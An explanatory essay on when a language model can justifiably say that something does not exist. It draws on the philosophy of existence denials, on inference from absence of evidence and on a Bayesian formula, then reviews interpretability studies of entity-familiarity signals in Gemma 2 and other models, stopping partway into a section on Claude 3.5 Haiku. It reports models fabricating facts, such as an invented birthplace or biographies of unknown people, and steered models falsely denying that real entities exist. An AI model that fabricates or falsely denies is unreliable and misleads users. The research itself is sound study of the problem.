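# When a language model should say that something does not exist

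## What it takes to know that something does not exist

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people now use them the way they once used an encyclopedia. A reader who looks up something an encyclopedia doesn't cover finds no article, but a chatbot has to write something in reply to every question, including those about people, places, books or words that the model does not recognise.

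Suppose someone asks when the Ostrander Clock Museum opened, and the model can recall nothing about a museum of that name. It might invent a year, and perhaps a founder, which is fabrication whether or not the museum exists. It might say that it does not know the museum, which is abstention and leaves open whether the museum exists. Or it might say that there is no such museum, which is a denial, and a false denial if the museum does exist. The question encourages fabrication because it presupposes, or takes for granted, that the museum exists.

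| Reply | If the museum exists | If there is no such museum |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1961." | A guess, very probably wrong | Wrong whatever the year, and it confirms a mistaken belief |
| "I don't know of that museum." | True, and not much help | True, but the asker may go on believing in the museum |
| "There is no such museum." | False | True, and the most useful thing to be told |

An abstention is a statement about the model, so it is true whether or not the thing exists. A denial is a claim about the world, but a model's failure to recognise a name is, on its face, only a fact about the model. Wordings such as "I can find no record of it" are strictly abstentions, though many readers will take them for denials.

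A language model relies on what it retained from training. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. After training, the model has the parameters but no longer has the documents, so it has no index to check for a missing entry. It can usually recall facts that many documents repeat, but a fact from one page of a local newspaper may leave no trace. The training data also contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff, so the parameters may hold no information about a museum that opened later. Many chatbots can also search the web, which helps with both problems, but a search can miss things that exist.

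### What a denial claims

Philosophers long found it puzzling that a denial of existence could be true. If "the Ostrander Clock Museum" names nothing, it is unclear what the sentence "the Ostrander Clock Museum does not exist" is about. Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, resolved this by rewriting such sentences. On his analysis, the phrase in his best-known example, "the present King of France", does not stand for an object. "The present King of France is bald" claims that exactly one thing is now King of France and that it is bald, which is false because France has no king. Likewise, if there is no museum, "the museum opened in 1961" is false, and so is the same sentence with any other year. Quine (1948), in *On What There Is*, extended the method to single names. "Pegasus" can be replaced with "the winged horse that was captured by Bellerophon" or, if no such description is available, with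 the made-up verb "pegasizes", so that denying Pegasus exists means claiming that nothing pegasizes. On this view, a denial of existence is a claim about everything there is, namely that none of it fits the name or description.

The choice of description matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Existence* reviews Saul Kripke's objections to treating a name as shorthand for facts about its bearer. Bill Gates would still have been Bill Gates if he had led an ordinary middle-income life, so "Bill Gates" cannot simply mean "the richest man in the world". Similarly, if a user thinks the clock museum is in Ohio but it is in Vermont, nothing fits the description "the Ostrander Clock Museum in Ohio", even though the museum exists. One proposed fix in the entry is to use a description that mentions the name itself, such as "the person named 'Bill Gates'". This is closer to what a chatbot's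 user wants to know, which is whether anything of roughly this kind has this name.

A model can fail to recognize a name for several different reasons. In the simplest case, the thing never existed and someone invented or misremembered the name, so a denial is true. If the name belongs to fiction, a denial is still true but leaves out what the asker most needs to know. Sherlock Holmes exists as a character in stories, and "Holmes does not exist", as *Negative existentials* points out, describes the actual world. A good reply gives both facts. A denial is a worse answer when the name is misspelt, because it may be literally correct that nothing has that exact spelling, yet wrong about the thing the asker had in mind.

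Then there are things known under another name. Quine borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege: "Morning Star" and "Evening Star" name the same body, and somebody had to watch the sky to find that out, because no amount of reflection on the two phrases would have shown it. A museum that changed its name last decade may be thoroughly familiar to a model under the old one, and a denial of the new one is false. A denial is false as well when the thing is merely too new, though the same sentence would have been true at the training cutoff. (The King of France shows the reverse. France did have kings, and the denial is true only because of the word "present".)

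### "I would have heard about it by now"

Nobody keeps a list of museums that were never founded, so people who say that something does not exist usually do so because they have come across no sign of it. People reason this way constantly. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg's book *Relying on Others* (2010) and chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) work out when this is reasonable. A person reasoning this way concludes that a claim p is false because "if p were true one would have heard about it by now", in the book's words as quoted in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* (Gerken, 2012).

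Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, goes through Goldberg's conditions with the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She dismisses it, because she would have heard. Her belief is reliable enough to count as knowledge if it meets five conditions (and if she is not right by some fluke):

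- Source existence: someone is disposed to report on matters of this kind, as the *New York Times* is on declarations of war.
- Reliable coverage: the source reliably uncovers and publicises such news.
- Sufficient interval: enough time has passed for the source to find out and publish. For a war, an hour might do.
- Silence: Victoria has come across no report of a war.
- Receptivity: she would have come across a report if there had been one. Her internet connection is working, for instance.

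A language model that recalls nothing about the clock museum meets the silence condition. Whether it meets the others depends on the museum. If the museum existed, somebody would have to have written about it. That requires that people who write about museums routinely cover ones of that size, and that they would have covered this one well before the training cutoff. The text would also have to have reached the training data and left something the model can recall. A model probably differs most from Victoria in receptivity, since she would hardly read about a war and forget it, while a model can process a whole page on the museum during training and recall none of it.

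Goldberg also separates knowing from being justified. Suppose the *New York Times* had been unable to report on foreign wars during the hour in which Victoria thought the matter over. Her premise that she would have heard is false for that hour, so she does not know that there is no war, even though there is none. She is still justified, because the premise holds often enough and her expectations fit the way news normally reaches her. She could also be justified but mistaken if Canada really had declared war. Justification requires sensitivity to how well one's sources cover the subject. A model that denied the existence of everything with an unfamiliar name would sometimes be right, but it would lack this sensitivity.

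In an Illinois Times column, Goldberg gives an example of the inference going wrong. He mentioned to a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen a great deal over two decades, and the friend confidently denied it, saying he would have heard if it were true. Poverty had in fact fallen, and the Center for Global Development puts the proportion of people below $1.90 a day at 35 percent in 1990 and 11 percent in 2013. Most of Goldberg's conditions hold for the friend. News organisations write about poverty, two decades is ample time for a report to appear, he had come across none, and he presumably followed the news closely enough to notice one. But the coverage was not reliable. The decline had attracted relatively little attention, understandably, since a gradual improvement across many countries is not news on any particular day. By contrast, Goldberg notes, anyone who has not heard that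 the Eiffel Tower collapsed can safely assume it is standing.

The friend's confidence is troubling because it would have been justified if the subject were the Eiffel Tower. The absence of information alone isn't enough to tell whether a subject is well covered or neglected.

Gaps in coverage also follow patterns. Bayruns García gives the example of Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s, who hears a colleague say that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no legitimate reason. Jim rejects this because the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. The claim is true, and Jim has not already heard about it because of racial injustice. Prejudice makes such reports less likely, and the structure of the society makes them less likely to reach people like him. The same newspaper might cover baseball very well, so a reader could reasonably infer from the lack of a report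 that the Yankees have not moved to Connecticut. Jim reasons badly even though he starts from the same kind of premise about the same kind of source. The text used to train language models is similarly uneven, with much more about some countries, languages and professions than others. A model that routinely denied the existence of anything with an unfamiliar name would do so most often for the subjects people have written about least.

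Goldberg's wording suits newspapers and other sources that investigate and report. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, restate it for sources of any kind. They require only that a source track whether something is so and make evidence of it available, so the account also covers eyesight and extends fairly easily to a model's memory. They merge source existence, reliable coverage and sufficient interval into a single condition, epistemic coverage. Their principle is that, for a high proportion of claims p, a person relying on the source has evidence for p if and only if p is true.

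From this they derive a result that sounds like a fallacy, that where coverage is good enough, lacking adequate evidence that a thing exists amounts to having adequate evidence that it does not. If the person has no evidence for p, then by the principle p is not true, so not-p is. The principle also applies to not-p, so the person has evidence for not-p. The slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence therefore holds only for badly covered subjects.

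The "if and only if" sets two requirements for a source. First, it should not miss things. The rest of this discussion uses "coverage" to mean the chance that a source would show a thing if the thing existed. Second, it should not report things that are false, as *Der Spiegel* did when it put an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, almost six years before he died. Pedersen and Kallestrup also endorse Axel Gelfert's point that evidence has to spread beyond whoever first picked it up. News passes from a reporter in the field to a global agency to a national one, and it can stop at any step. To reach a language model, it must also get through the collection of training text and the training itself, so there are more steps at which it can be lost.

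All of this depends on a counterfactual, "I would have known". Kallestrup (2016), in *Knowing from not knowing*, holds that a person who knows this counterfactual independently can gain knowledge from ignorance. The knowledge must be independent because not having heard of something doesn't show that one would have heard of it. The psychologist Mazor, in *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model*, argues that people get this knowledge from a rough internal model of their own perception and memory. For example, a shopper who smells no durian, a pungent fruit, suspects that the shop has none and sniffs a mandarin to make sure. Smelling the mandarin strengthens the conclusion by showing that the shopper's nose works, even though it gives no information about the shop's stock of durians.

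Mazor reviews memory experiments that point the same way. In one, people who had memorised a list of names were more confident about whether their own name had been on it than about whether other names had, both when their name had been on the list and when it had not. People remember their own name better, and they know that they do. Fritz Strack, Jens Förster and Lioba Werth showed that changing people's beliefs about their memory can change what they deny having seen. They led one group to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and another group to believe the opposite. The people who thought common words were easier to remember were more likely to judge a common word new, apparently because they thought they would have remembered it. People can also be wrong about what they would notice. They spot an inverted N among ordinary Ns at once, yet when asked to look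 for one, they search slowly through the whole display before concluding that it is absent, as if they did not know how conspicuous it would have been.

### Complete lists

In some domains the records are complete, so nobody has to estimate how much they cover. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives the example of an airline's database that contains every flight and the cities it connects. A user who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse concludes that flight 103 does not fly that route, although no entry says so. Reiter named the rule behind this conclusion the closed world assumption, which treats a statement as false if it cannot be proved from the database. Under the open world assumption, an unproved statement stays undecided. *AI Fundamentals* (Simi, 2017) shows the difference with a table of flights that lists no direct connection from Cleveland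 to North Bay. Asked whether there is one, a system that follows classical logic answers "I don't know", while a system that adds the closed world assumption to the same data answers "No".

Reiter wanted to avoid storing negative facts. His small example has four teachers and three students, so there are twelve possible pairings, of which four hold. A database that had to list who does not teach whom would need eight more entries, and in realistic cases the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones. He acknowledges that the rule presumes total knowledge of the domain. When a database holds only partial knowledge, the rule can produce a contradiction. If the records establish that one of two people did something but not which one, the database can prove neither claim, so the rule denies both, and the two denials together contradict the records. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in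 Horn databases, a large class that contains no such either-or statements.

A complete list is an official record that contains every member of a category, so anything missing from it was not in the category on the date of the record. A logic exercise from UT Austin uses a university registrar's database and a rule that nobody graduates without an English course. The registrar's records are a good candidate for a complete list because, for graduation purposes, a student has not taken a course that the registrar has not recorded. Such a list partly determines the facts it records. Even a carefully edited museum guidebook can be incomplete, because a museum can open without the editors hearing of it.

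A complete list can rule things out only within its scope and as of its date. One airline's database can't rule out a route on another carrier, and last month's copy can't rule out a route that opened this week. Even if a complete list was in a model's training text, the model would have to recall it without omissions or consult it again.

### How much a failure to recognise proves

Most names lie somewhere between the airline database and the poverty statistics, and for those the support for a denial comes in degrees. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the degrees exact. People seem to follow it roughly without being taught: *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* describes two experiments in which participants decided whether an absence was a coincidence or part of a real pattern, and their judgments were consistent with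 a simple Bayesian model, in which an absence tells more the less one expected it. For a name that a model does not recognise, the theorem gives

P(exists | not recognised) = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

where e is the prior chance that the thing exists, before anyone considers whether the model recognises it; c is coverage, the chance that the model would recognise the thing if it existed; and f is the chance that an invented thing seems familiar. Mazor makes the same point in the vocabulary of medical testing, where c is the sensitivity of the test and 1 − f its specificity. A sound inference from absence needs both.

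Suppose e is 0.9, because people mostly ask about real things, and f is 0.05. Out of 1,000 questions, 900 then concern something real and 100 something invented, and 5 of the invented names seem familiar to the model. If coverage is 0.99, the model fails to recognise 9 real things and 95 invented ones, so the probability that an unrecognised thing exists is 9/104, or about 0.09. If coverage is 0.30, the model fails to recognise 630 real things and the same 95 invented ones, so the probability is 630/725, or about 0.87, barely below the initial 0.9.

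In both cases, the model's only evidence is that it does not recognise the name. With coverage of 0.99, that evidence supports a denial, at least a hedged one. With coverage of 0.30, a denial would be false about seven times in eight, so the model should abstain.

A model needs higher coverage to deny that something exists than one might guess. With the same e and f, the chance that the thing exists drops to one half only when c reaches about 0.89, and getting it below one in a hundred takes a c of about 0.999. How low the chance should be before a model denies anything depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the list is complete, c equals 1 and the numerator is zero, so a thing missing from the list does not exist, however likely it seemed beforehand.

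The prior also matters, and it changes with who is asking. If a tester gives the model mostly invented names, so that e is 0.2, an unrecognised name belongs to something real only about 16 percent of the time, even with coverage of 0.30. A model that denies unfamiliar names could therefore do well in such a test and badly with ordinary users. The value of f matters less for denials. If half of all invented names seemed familiar, the figure of 0.09 would rise only to about 0.15. A high f does its damage when the model takes invented names for real ones, which it may go on to describe. What makes a name seem familiar to a model is a separate, empirical question.

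Brewer (2024) argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that the probabilistic view cannot make sense of the paleosciences, where researchers argue from missing evidence even though they did not much expect to find any. The formula does give such arguments some force, since missing evidence might still lower the probability that something exists from 0.90 to 0.87. But a drop that small seems too little to justify a flat denial. A geologist may have good practical reasons to assume that something is absent and revise that assumption later, but if a chatbot tells someone that a museum does not exist, that person will probably stop looking for it.

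Checking a second source helps less with poor coverage than one would hope. Suppose the model with coverage of 0.30 also searches the web, and the search finds 90 percent of real museums and returns a spurious result for 5 percent of invented ones. If the two sources miss museums independently, two blanks lower the chance that the museum exists from 0.87 to about 0.41. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a museum that hardly anyone has written about will be missing from both the training text and the search results for the same reason. If the model also fails to recognise every museum that the search misses, the chance is about 0.50.

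## Gemma 2: internal signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

When a language model reads a name, its internal activations differ depending on whether it can recall anything about the thing named. Researchers can measure this difference before the model starts to answer, so it is a natural thing to examine when looking for what might lead the model to say that something does not exist.

Much of this work uses Gemma 2, a family of small models that Google released in 2024. Google published the parameters, so anyone can run the models and change what happens inside them. Gemma 2 2B has roughly two billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial chatbot. It comes as a base model, which only continues text, and as a chat model, which Google trained further to answer questions. (Anthropic has studied similar signals in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, where familiar names switch off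 a default refusal.)

### Hidden states and sparse autoencoders

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token with a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Gemma 2 2B, each hidden state has 2,304 numbers, and each of the model's 26 layers adds to them. Within a layer, a part called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part processes each token separately. By the middle layers, the hidden state at the end of "Yellow Submarine" can reflect the whole title, and perhaps the fact that the Beatles recorded it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

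A single number in the list rarely means anything a person could read. Information tends to lie in directions, which are fixed patterns of increases and decreases across all 2,304 numbers. To find them, researchers train a second and much simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, to take hidden states apart and put them back together:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here x is the hidden state, b is a fixed starting list, each d is a direction, and each a is the amount of that direction to add. The autoencoder has many thousands of directions. For each one, it computes a score from x and sets the amount to zero if the score falls below a threshold. Training penalises both the squared difference between x and the rebuilt list and the number of directions in use. The second penalty makes the autoencoder sparse, meaning that it tends to describe each hidden state with a few directions. For example,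 the hidden state at the end of "Michael Jordan" might be described by a large amount of a "basketball" direction and a small amount of a "Chicago" one.

A latent is a direction together with its amount, and it fires when that amount is above zero. Researchers work out what each latent stands for after training, by looking at which texts make it fire, because the training doesn't specify what latents should mean.

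### A latent for known names and a latent for unknown ones

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method to look for latents that track whether a model can recall facts about an entity. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a database of facts. They gave the base versions of Gemma 2 sentences to finish, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and checked the answers. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, labelled it unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that some labels are wrong, because a model can guess a fact correctly, or know an entity but miss the facts they asked for.

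Ferrando and colleagues then ran the model on prompts about both groups and recorded which latents fired at the last token of each name. A latent's separation score is the share of known entities on which it fires minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse for a latent that marks unknown names. For example, a latent that fires on 90 percent of known players and 10 percent of unknown players scores 0.8 for players. To find signals that work for names in general, they compared each latent's lowest score across the four types and picked the latent with the highest. They excluded latents that fired on more than 2 percent of random tokens.

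Scores rose through the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The best known-entity latent fires on "LeBron James", "San Francisco" and "Yellow Submarine". The best unknown-entity latent fires on "Wilson Brown", "Anthon" and "Turquoise Submarine". It also fires on "Michael Joordan", so one extra letter in Michael Jordan's name is enough to activate it.

Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the latents' activity and how predictable the wording was. Predictability was a possible explanation because the last word of a famous title is easy to guess from the words before it. On a large sample of web text, they compared each latent's activity with the probability the model had given to the token it was reading. The correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B and zero for the unknown-entity one.

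### Raising and removing the signals

A latent that fires on unfamiliar names might still have no effect on what the model writes. To find out, Ferrando and colleagues used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

new x = x + α·d

They steered the chat model at the last token of the name and at the markers that close the user's question, and set α so that the addition was about twice the size of the hidden state. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B refused some of 100 questions about unknown entities and answered the others. Refusing here covers any reply that gives no answer, whether an abstention or a denial. Raising the unknown-entity latent made the model refuse almost every question, and also made it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player.

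Steering in the opposite direction worked less well. Raising the known-entity latent reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. It could still make a model fabricate in individual cases. The chat model refused when asked about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented details when the known-entity latent was raised.

In another test, Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown direction from the model by altering every set of parameters that writes to the hidden state so that none could add anything along that direction. Refusals fell sharply. As a control, they steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker patterns.

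It is a little surprising that this worked on the chat model, because the autoencoders came from the base model, which nobody had trained to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the later training repurposed an existing signal.

Strengthening the unknown-entity latent changed how the model answered a question about where Leo Barnhorst was born. Barnhorst played in the NBA in the early 1950s, but the model could recall nothing correct about him. With no steering, it fabricated a birthplace, Berlin. At a strength of 200, it abstained, writing that it had no access to such information. At 400, it wrote that it could find no information about a player of that name, which many readers would take as a denial that he existed. At 700, it asked for the correct spelling, and at 800 it took the question to be about a soccer player called Leo Barnhart.

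### How the unknown signal interferes with recall

Ferrando and colleagues also traced how the signal affects the recall of facts. Attention consists of many units called heads. In the early layers of Gemma 2, some heads gather the parts of a name into its last token. Later heads fetch facts from that token and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of these heads retrieve words such as "NBA", "Clippers" and "Raptors". For the song "Boombastic", they retrieve "reggae" and "Jamaican".

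These heads attend more to familiar names. Raising the unknown-entity latent lowered their attention to the name even when the entity was known, and raising the known-entity latent increased it. In Gemma 2 2B, the drop was significantly larger than with nine of ten random latents. The result was weaker in Gemma 2 9B, where the top unknown-entity latent outperformed only one of ten random latents, although the second-ranked one outperformed nine. So, at least in the smaller model, the unknown-entity signal makes the model less likely to retrieve facts about the name.

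The signals have less effect on the model's reports about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B questions of the form "Are you sure you know the movie …? Answer yes or no." It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" as expected, but only slightly for unknown entities. Asking a small model whether it knows something is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the signal.

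They also looked for latents that predict a wrong answer when the model does not refuse, using the hidden state just before the answer starts in the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B. The best latent reached an AUROC of 0.732. AUROC is the probability that a score correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In ordinary text, this latent fires on passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation, a game whose platforms the publisher has yet to announce, or a patient whose condition the hospital has not disclosed. The fire's cause and the patient's condition exist, but the passages don't report them.

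### Whether models use these signals when nobody steers them

Steering shows what a model does when a signal is made very strong, but the model may not rely on that signal in normal use. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) examined the same two latents in Gemma 2 2B with this in mind. On 800 entities held back from the original search, the known-entity latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent did so with an AUROC of 0.745. Steering again increased refusals, from 33 to 79 percent on 400 questions about unknown entities. Counting refusals by matching stock phrases, as Ferrando and colleagues had done, would have put the second figure at 92 percent, so part of the near-total refusal they reported came from their counting method.

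The published steering raises the unknown-entity latent to about 118. Without steering, the latent never went above 32 in 400 questions. When Che and Li set it to 15.5 at a single token, a high value but within the normal range, refusals rose only from 37 to 38.5 percent. Setting it to 118 at the same token raised them to 49 percent. They also copied the latent's value from questions about unknown entities into matching questions about known ones. This reproduced only about 12 percent of the normal difference in refusals between the two kinds of question, an amount that chance could explain.

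They also tested things with two names, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also called BFP4F. The model answered questions about them correctly about 11 percentage points more often when the question used the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the known-entity latent recovered none. The hidden state at the name contains the information that helps the model answer, but this single latent does not seem to carry it.

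These results do not quite contradict the earlier removal test, because Che and Li changed a single token, while Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown direction from the whole model. Che and Li also tested a different direction, one that controls refusals of instructions. Removing it at one token lowered refusals by about 5 points, and removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. The effect of the unknown direction may be similarly spread out. The latent seems to be a decent indicator of what the model can recall, but to have only a weak effect on the model's behavior at normal strength.

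Che and Li also sorted the refusals by what they said, which bears directly on denials.

| What the reply said | Without steering | With the unknown-entity latent raised |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know or is uncertain | 52 | 116 |
| The entity does not exist, or the question's premise is wrong | 43 | 105 |
| The model lacks access or ability | 29 | 79 |
| A plain refusal | 8 | 16 |
| All refusals, out of 400 questions | 132 | 316 |

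All 400 questions concerned entities from Wikidata, so a reply that one of them does not exist is almost certainly a false denial. Some replies in the second row may have rejected only the premise, for instance by objecting that a song is not a film. The number of replies in that row still more than doubled after steering, but they made up about a third of refusals both before and after. Raising the signal made the model much less likely to answer, but had little effect on whether it refused by abstaining or by denying that the entity exists. That must depend largely on something else, perhaps the wording of the question or the examples in the chat model's training.

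In other models too, detecting unfamiliar names has been easier than controlling what the model does about them. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model from Alibaba. The best single latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. A probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the hidden state, reached 0.887, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Steering with the single latent did not make the model refuse more appropriately.

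Vicentino then switched off 200 latents at once. This had a far larger effect than switching off 200 random ones, but it made the model fabricate more. When another model checked the answers, wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62 to 77 percent, and right ones had fallen from 8 percent to none. The rise in wrong answers is the clearer finding because right answers were rare to begin with.

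In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and the probes perfectly separated real entities from invented ones. The invented names were easy to tell from real ones, such as a country called Norlandia. The direction that best separated the two groups was nearly perpendicular to the one that produced refusals, and adding a version of it made the model fabricate more. One latent fired on 88 percent of the invented names and none of the real ones, but even amplifying it to fifty times its normal strength did not change refusals.

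Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered Gemma-4-12B, a later Google model, along the difference between its average hidden states for famous and unfamiliar Polish athletes. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24 to 100 percent. Steering towards "familiar" cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73 percent to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of people it had no information about. Steering by the same amount in random directions only garbled the text. Because the steering acted at every token, the experiment doesn't show how much the model uses this direction on its own. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* describes a way to train the benefit of such steering into a model's parameters, so that it answers questions within its knowledge and abstains on others without intervention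 at run time.

A model can also have a clear internal signal for unfamiliar names and still almost never refuse or hedge. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish models, called Bielik, on famous, obscure and invented names. Probes separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Yet the models refused only twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented ones.

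The Bielik results also show that recognising a name is different from knowing facts about the person. The smallest model separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, but under a strict standard, it described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts. The largest model met that standard for 19 of them.

### The same signals in other languages

If these signals concern the thing named, they should not depend much on the language of the question. Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions and tested them on English questions about the same names, and vice versa. The probes kept 96 to 101 percent of their AUROC. On names the probes had not been trained on, those for the Bielik models kept 98 to 100 percent, but those for two Gemma 4 models kept only 74 to 93 percent. The names stayed in Polish throughout, so this tests the question's wording more than translation.

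Training on text in the relevant language affects familiarity scores. Brzezinka grouped 1,200 real Polish entities by how many people read about them on Polish Wikipedia. In Mistral-NeMo, a model with no special training in Polish, familiarity scores correlated only weakly with this popularity, at 0.10. The correlation was 0.28 in a version that developers had trained further on Polish text. A name's familiarity thus partly reflects what a developer chose to include in the training data.

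An informal steering experiment on the base version of Gemma 2 2B compared English and Arabic. It added the internal features that were active for Michael Jordan, but not for the made-up Michael Batkin, to the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". At double strength, the probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4 to 12.5 percent, making it the most likely next word. At five times the strength, the effect disappeared. In Arabic, normal strength helped the model predict the target word, "ball", but double strength disrupted the prediction.

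In Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and adding the tower's features to an invented tower made "Dubai" a more likely answer. The features carried the model's association with the name even though it was false. They also carried facts about particular entities, such as a connection to basketball, so adding them was a cruder intervention than raising a general signal of familiarity.

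### Entity cells

The latents discussed so far respond to known or unknown names in general. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that respond to one entity. A neuron here is one of the small units inside a layer that detects a pattern and adds something to the hidden state. The title refers to an old idea in neuroscience that a brain might have one cell for one's grandmother. The researchers wrote varied prompts about each of 200 popular entities and searched for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to each one. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 percent of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

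In one test, reversing and tripling the output of the cell for Barack Obama cut the model's recall of facts about him to about an eighth of normal, while recall about Donald Trump stayed the same. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this kind of test.

In the reverse experiment, Yona and colleagues replaced the name of an entity in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and switched on that entity's cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer appeared among its five most likely next tokens 63 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when they switched on another entity's cell. They chose the best strength for each entity separately, which somewhat inflates the 63 percent figure.

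Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell, as did variants of "FBI" and the name of Paris in several languages. By contrast, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2. A model might still link a misspelled name to the right entity while a general signal marks the name as unfamiliar, although nobody has shown both in one model.

The evidence for entity cells is weaker outside Qwen2.5-7B, and all 200 entities are famous. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid also share a cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, so at least some cells probably respond to a word that both names contain.

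### Why "unknown" does not mean "nonexistent"

The unknown-entity latent fires on "Turquoise Submarine", but this does not show that it detects things that do not exist. The same list of examples includes Anthon, a small town in Iowa. Ferrando and colleagues selected the latent using only entities from Wikidata, and the unknown group consisted of real players (such as Leo Barnhorst), films, cities and songs about which the model had got every fact wrong. Because the selection used no invented names, it could not have favoured a latent that distinguishes obscure things from imaginary ones.

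Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent fired on 53 percent of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76 and 13 percent. This is roughly the right behaviour for a signal of what the model can recall, but all the songs exist, so reading the unknown-entity latent as a signal of nonexistence would have been wrong for more than half of them.

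By the formula from the previous section, such a signal would give little support for a denial. Suppose that 90 percent of the recent songs people ask about are real. Even if the latent in Gemma 2 2B fired on every invented title, its firing would lower the probability that a song exists only from 0.90 to about 0.83.

Galeone and colleagues found one attention head in Gemma 2 2B that separated common from obscure real entities with an AUROC of 0.993, so the head responds to how well the model knows an entity as well as to whether the entity exists. Before steering, Gemma-4-12B refused 81 percent of Brzezinka's questions about obscure real athletes and 64 percent of those about invented ones. With 42 athletes in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but a detector of nonexistence should have led the model to refuse more of the questions about invented athletes.

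Things can also be familiar without existing. The list of entity cells includes Thor and King Arthur, and Thor's cell passed the suppression test. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates statements with newly invented terms, which no model can have seen, from statements with fictional ones, such as words from Dothraki, the language made up for *Game of Thrones*. Neither kind refers to anything real, but a model may well recognise the fictional terms. A model that judged existence by familiarity would therefore wrongly reject Barnhorst and accept Thor.

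Hidden states may still hold some information about whether a name is invented. Brzezinka trained probes to tell real Polish names from invented ones, and they reached AUROCs between 0.859 and 0.934 on four models. A classifier given only the spelling reached 0.786. In Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, famous and obscure real names had similar scores, while invented names had distinctly different ones. A probe that measured only fame would not produce this pattern. Part of the probes' advantage over the spelling classifier may come from how natural the names sound, since Brzezinka matched the invented names for length but not for common letter patterns or for how often their parts occur.

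No probe, however good, could tell whether a thing exists if it left no trace in the training text. The model's hidden state can reflect only the words of the thing's name and of the question. A probe could judge at most whether the name sounds plausible, and "the Ostrander Clock Museum" sounds equally plausible whether or not anyone ever founded it.

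## Claude 3.5 Haiku: a default refusal that familiar names switch off

The Gemma experiments don't explain most of the steps between reading a name and refusing to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trace some of those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that the company released in October 2024. They conclude that in a chat the model declines to answer by default, and that recognising a name switches the refusal off.

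### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to the next word. To draw one, researchers build a replacement model, a copy of the original in which a simpler component imitates the parts that process each token separately. Like the latents of a sparse autoencoder, the component's features are mostly inactive on any given prompt, and many have a meaning that people can recognise. The component built for Haiku has 30 million features. Each node in the graph is an active feature, and each arrow shows how much one feature raises or lowers another's activation. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes the method.

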